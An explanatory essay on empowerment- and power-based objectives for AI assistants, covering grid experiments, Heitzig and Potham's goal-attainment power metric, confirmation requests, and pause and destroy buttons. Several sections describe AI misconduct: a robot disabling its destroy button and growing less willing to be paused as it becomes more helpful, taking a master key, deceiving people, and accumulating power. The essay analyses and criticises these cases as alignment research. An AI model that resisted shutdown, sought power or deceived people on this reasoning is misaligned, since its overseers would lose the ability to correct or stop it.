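| What the assistant can do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row shows how much the objective matters. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them.

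In one grid, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no need to go there. The baseline assistant, which acts at random, would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowerment. It would not count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

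The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 grids. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. When the assistant maximised the sum, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those grids and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. A sum also lets a large gain for one person offset another's loss, and it requires information about what every bystander can do.

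### Counting the goals a person can attain

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for handling many people at once. It also replaces empowerment with a measure based on goals. A goal g is a condition that a person might want to bring about, represented by the set of states in which it holds. The robot considers a wide range of goals and assesses how well the person could attain each one if they tried, without trying to guess which goal the person has.

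This *goal-attainment capability* is

C_g(s) = 1 if g holds in s, and γ_h · E[ C_g(s′) ] otherwise,

or 0 if the episode has ended without g. Here γ_h is the person's discount factor. The average E uses a model of how the person acts when pursuing g, how other people act, and what the robot will do. C is therefore a probability of success that counts for less the longer success takes.

A person's *individual power* in bits is

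I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1 and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. A person who can attain any of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the person has only a 50% chance with each goal, the sum is 4 · 0.25 = 1 and their power is 0 bits. The exponent makes a few reliable options worth more than many unreliable ones.

Heitzig and Potham prove that this formula for I follows from a list of conditions. For example, the names of the goals must not matter, adding an unattainable goal must not change anything, and the power of a person playing two unrelated games must be the sum of their powers in each. But their conditions allow several formulas for C, and they chose the simplest.

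This measure gives no credit for the seven useless switches that fooled empowerment, as long as nobody's possible goals include the switch settings. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* explains how the measures are connected. It proves that

a floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment,

where goal revelation, as before, is what an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching. High individual power therefore guarantees some empowerment, but high empowerment guarantees nothing about goals.

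High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a panel has four buttons, each labelled with a different goal, and somebody rewires it so that each button does what the next one should. A person who keeps trusting the labels never gets what they want, but an observer who knows the wiring can still work out which goal they were pursuing, so goal revelation stays at its maximum of 2 bits.

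The paper also derives a lower limit on goal revelation that designers could estimate from records of a deployed system. This limit compares how often people attain the goals they pursue with how often they would do so by chance. It could help designers monitor whether users are losing power, although the paper doesn't claim that any of the three quantities is a safe objective by itself.

### From one person to many

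To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h(s)),

where h ranges over the people and ξ > 0 sets the aversion to inequality. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, enough for one choice between two certain outcomes. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2, so P = 0. If the robot takes away one person's choice and raises the other's power to 10 bits, the sum is slightly above 1 and P falls just below 0. No gain for the second person can make up for the first person's loss.

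With ξ = 1, this protection disappears when there is a third person. If three people have 1 bit each, P is −0.58. If one of them drops to 0 bits while the other two rise to 3 bits, P rises to −0.32, so the robot would take away that person's last choice. To prevent this no matter how much k other people gain, ξ must be at least log₂(k + 1). For eight billion people that is about 33, and at that value P depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

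The robot's long-term score, L, adds up discounted terms based on P at each time step and penalises uncertainty and uneven power over time. The robot *softly maximises* this score, choosing each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β · Q), where Q is the action's expected long-term score in bits and β sets how strongly the robot prefers better actions. With β = 5, an action whose Q is 1 bit higher is 32 times as likely to be chosen.

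The robot maximises the metric only softly because the metric will almost certainly miss something important about power, and a robot that maximised it completely could push whatever is missing to an extreme. This also means the robot will sometimes choose an action that its own metric rates as harmful.

Heitzig and Potham tested their earlier version of the metric in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from the rest of the space. The robot was never told which square the person wanted to reach, and it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

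### Asking twice

The proposal also predicts how such a robot would treat orders. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The robot can commit in advance to acting only after k matching orders in a row, meaning the first order and k − 1 confirmations. If the orders don't match, the person and the robot start again. Each order takes one step, and γ_h = 0.99.

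With k = 2, both orders are right with probability 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.01. With probability 0.18 they disagree and the process restarts. Each round is discounted by 0.99² = 0.9801, so the person's capability is

C = (0.9801 · 0.81) / (1 − 0.9801 · 0.18) = 0.964.

| Matching orders needed | Capability for each goal | Individual power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
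| 2 | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |

The robot therefore does best by asking for confirmation once. Asking again, for a third order, would prevent a few more mistakes, but not enough to justify the delay. In the 2025 version of the paper, the robot asks twice because that version doesn't discount the first round. The prediction that the robot will ask for confirmation is more reliable than the exact number of times.

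Under the same formula, if a person makes mistakes 1% of the time, the robot doesn't ask them to confirm an order, and if they make mistakes 30% of the time, it asks twice. At 49%, the robot again acts on the first order, because the confirmations would be almost random and add little except delay. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would never ask, since empowerment doesn't account for human error.

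### Short menus and off switches

Human error also limits how many options the robot should offer. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person choosing from k options picks the one they want with probability e^b / (e^b + k − 1), where b measures how carefully they choose. The best number of options is then about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With b = 2 and ζ = 2, this gives about 6 options, for an individual power of 1.09 bits. Offering 20 options would reduce that power to 0.65 bits, although empowerment would rise from 2.6 to 4.3 bits. The best number also depends on ζ, the designer's preference for reliability, and would be about 13 with ζ = 1.5.

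The model of shutdown has a pause button and a destroy button, and the robot can enable or disable both. While the robot is running, its help raises the person's power from x bits to y bits. Each enabled button adds 1 bit, because the person can also decide whether to press it.

When x and y are large, Heitzig and Potham find that enabling the pause button is better than disabling both buttons if

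p · γ_r · (y − x) < 1,

where p is the probability that the person will pause the robot at each step and γ_r is the robot's discount factor. The button adds 1 bit, but each pause costs the person y − x bits. With y = 100, x = 90 and γ_r = 0.99, their simulation has the robot enable the button if p is below about 1/11.

The robot usually disables the destroy button, because a person who pressed it would permanently lose the robot's help. If the robot estimates that people are very unlikely to press the button, it may leave the button enabled.

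The condition implies that a more helpful robot is less willing to be paused. This problem may be worse than it appears in the simulation, because the calculation appears to use y, the person's power in bits, instead of the 2^(−y) in the definition of L. Under the definition as written, with ξ = 1 and η = 1 (η is the aversion to uneven power over time), the robot in the same example would enable the pause button only if p were below about 1 in 1,000.

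The evidence for the different predictions varies a lot:

| Prediction | Support |
|---|---|
| Offers a limited number of options | Formula derived for one error-prone person |
| Asks for confirmation | Formula derived for one person, one pair of goals and a robot that ignores the future; best number found numerically |
| Makes binding promises about its behaviour | Proved for one perfectly rational person |
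| Allows pausing but not destruction | Toy model, using approximations and a simulation |
| Follows social norms and shares resources evenly | Argued informally |
| Manipulates beliefs or gains power by accident | Argued informally |

### The warehouse again

The warehouse robot could do nothing, take a master key or accept shutdown. The nine states don't include any people, so applying a measure of human power requires extra assumptions. Suppose a worker has four possible goals. The worker can attain all four if the robot does nothing, but only two if it takes the key, because it then gets in their way in rooms they need. If the robot shuts down, the worker can attain three, since the fourth requires its help.

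| | Do nothing | Gain access | Accept shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals the worker can attain | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Worker's power | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| Probability of choosing it, β = 1 | 44% | 22% | 33% |
| Probability of choosing it, β = 5 | 79% | 2% | 19% |

The probabilities assume that the robot considers only the worker's power immediately after its choice. Ranking the options by the worker's power puts taking the key last and shutdown second, whereas the robot's own POWER and empowerment both put taking the key first and shutdown last. With soft maximisation, the robot still takes the key about one time in 40 when β = 5, and β has to be about 10 to bring this below one in 1,000.

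A designer could also set a minimum for the worker's power. A minimum of 1.5 bits would let the robot do nothing or shut down but not take the key, however large the reward. Heitzig and Potham discuss a similar constraint, in which the robot may pursue other tasks as long as human power doesn't fall in the long run. They warn that a strict version may be impossible to satisfy.

These results depend on the assumed numbers, though. If the key let the robot fetch tools and raised the worker's attainable goals to five, a robot following the same metric would take the key.

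### What the robot has to assume about people

The largest objection is that the robot calculates human power from its own model of human behaviour. If the model wrongly predicts that people can use a complicated machine, the robot will count building one as empowering them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a flawed model or set of goals could lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent researchers to look for failures. The bounds that connect individual power to empowerment also apply to real people only as far as the model is accurate.

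The list of possible goals is another weak point. If it includes ten versions of one goal and one of another, the first gets ten times the weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state in the robot's model as a possible goal instead of using a separate list. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but it also counts the settings of the seven useless switches as goals, so the measure loses its main advantage over empowerment.

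As a middle course, the robot could weight the goals by how likely people are to have them and update the weights as it learns. Heitzig and Potham suggest this as future work. It would make the robot more useful, but the robot would lose some of the caution that comes from not guessing what people want.

The robot might also deceive people to empower them. Suppose two neighbours would each share a well fairly if they expected the other to do so, but each correctly expects the other to take too much. A robot that convinced each that the other was generous could raise their chances of getting what they want. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise human power as the metric measures it. They also propose a penalty on the gap between what people believe about one another and what the robot's model predicts. I think such a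 penalty is necessary, because people with false beliefs are less able to notice when the robot is wrong. But the penalty covers only beliefs about how other people will behave, so the robot could still mislead people about itself.

A robot guided by this metric would resist being destroyed whenever people depend on it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that at every step it has a small chance of breaking down or turning against people. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it, which would reduce the difference between y and x and therefore the loss from a pause. They don't show that the robot would then accept being destroyed, as operators would need it to if its model of people were badly wrong.

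A robot may gain power while helping people. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. The research increases human power, but it increases the robot's power more. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people aren't losing anything.

Power that a robot has but isn't expected to use could become a problem if its goals or behaviour later change. The metric measures what people can attain given what the robot is expected to do, so a robot that could lock every door gets the same score as one that couldn't, if it is expected to leave them open. The assumption that the robot might turn against people addresses this, because its extra power then counts as a risk to them. The weight given to this risk depends on the failure rate the designer chooses.
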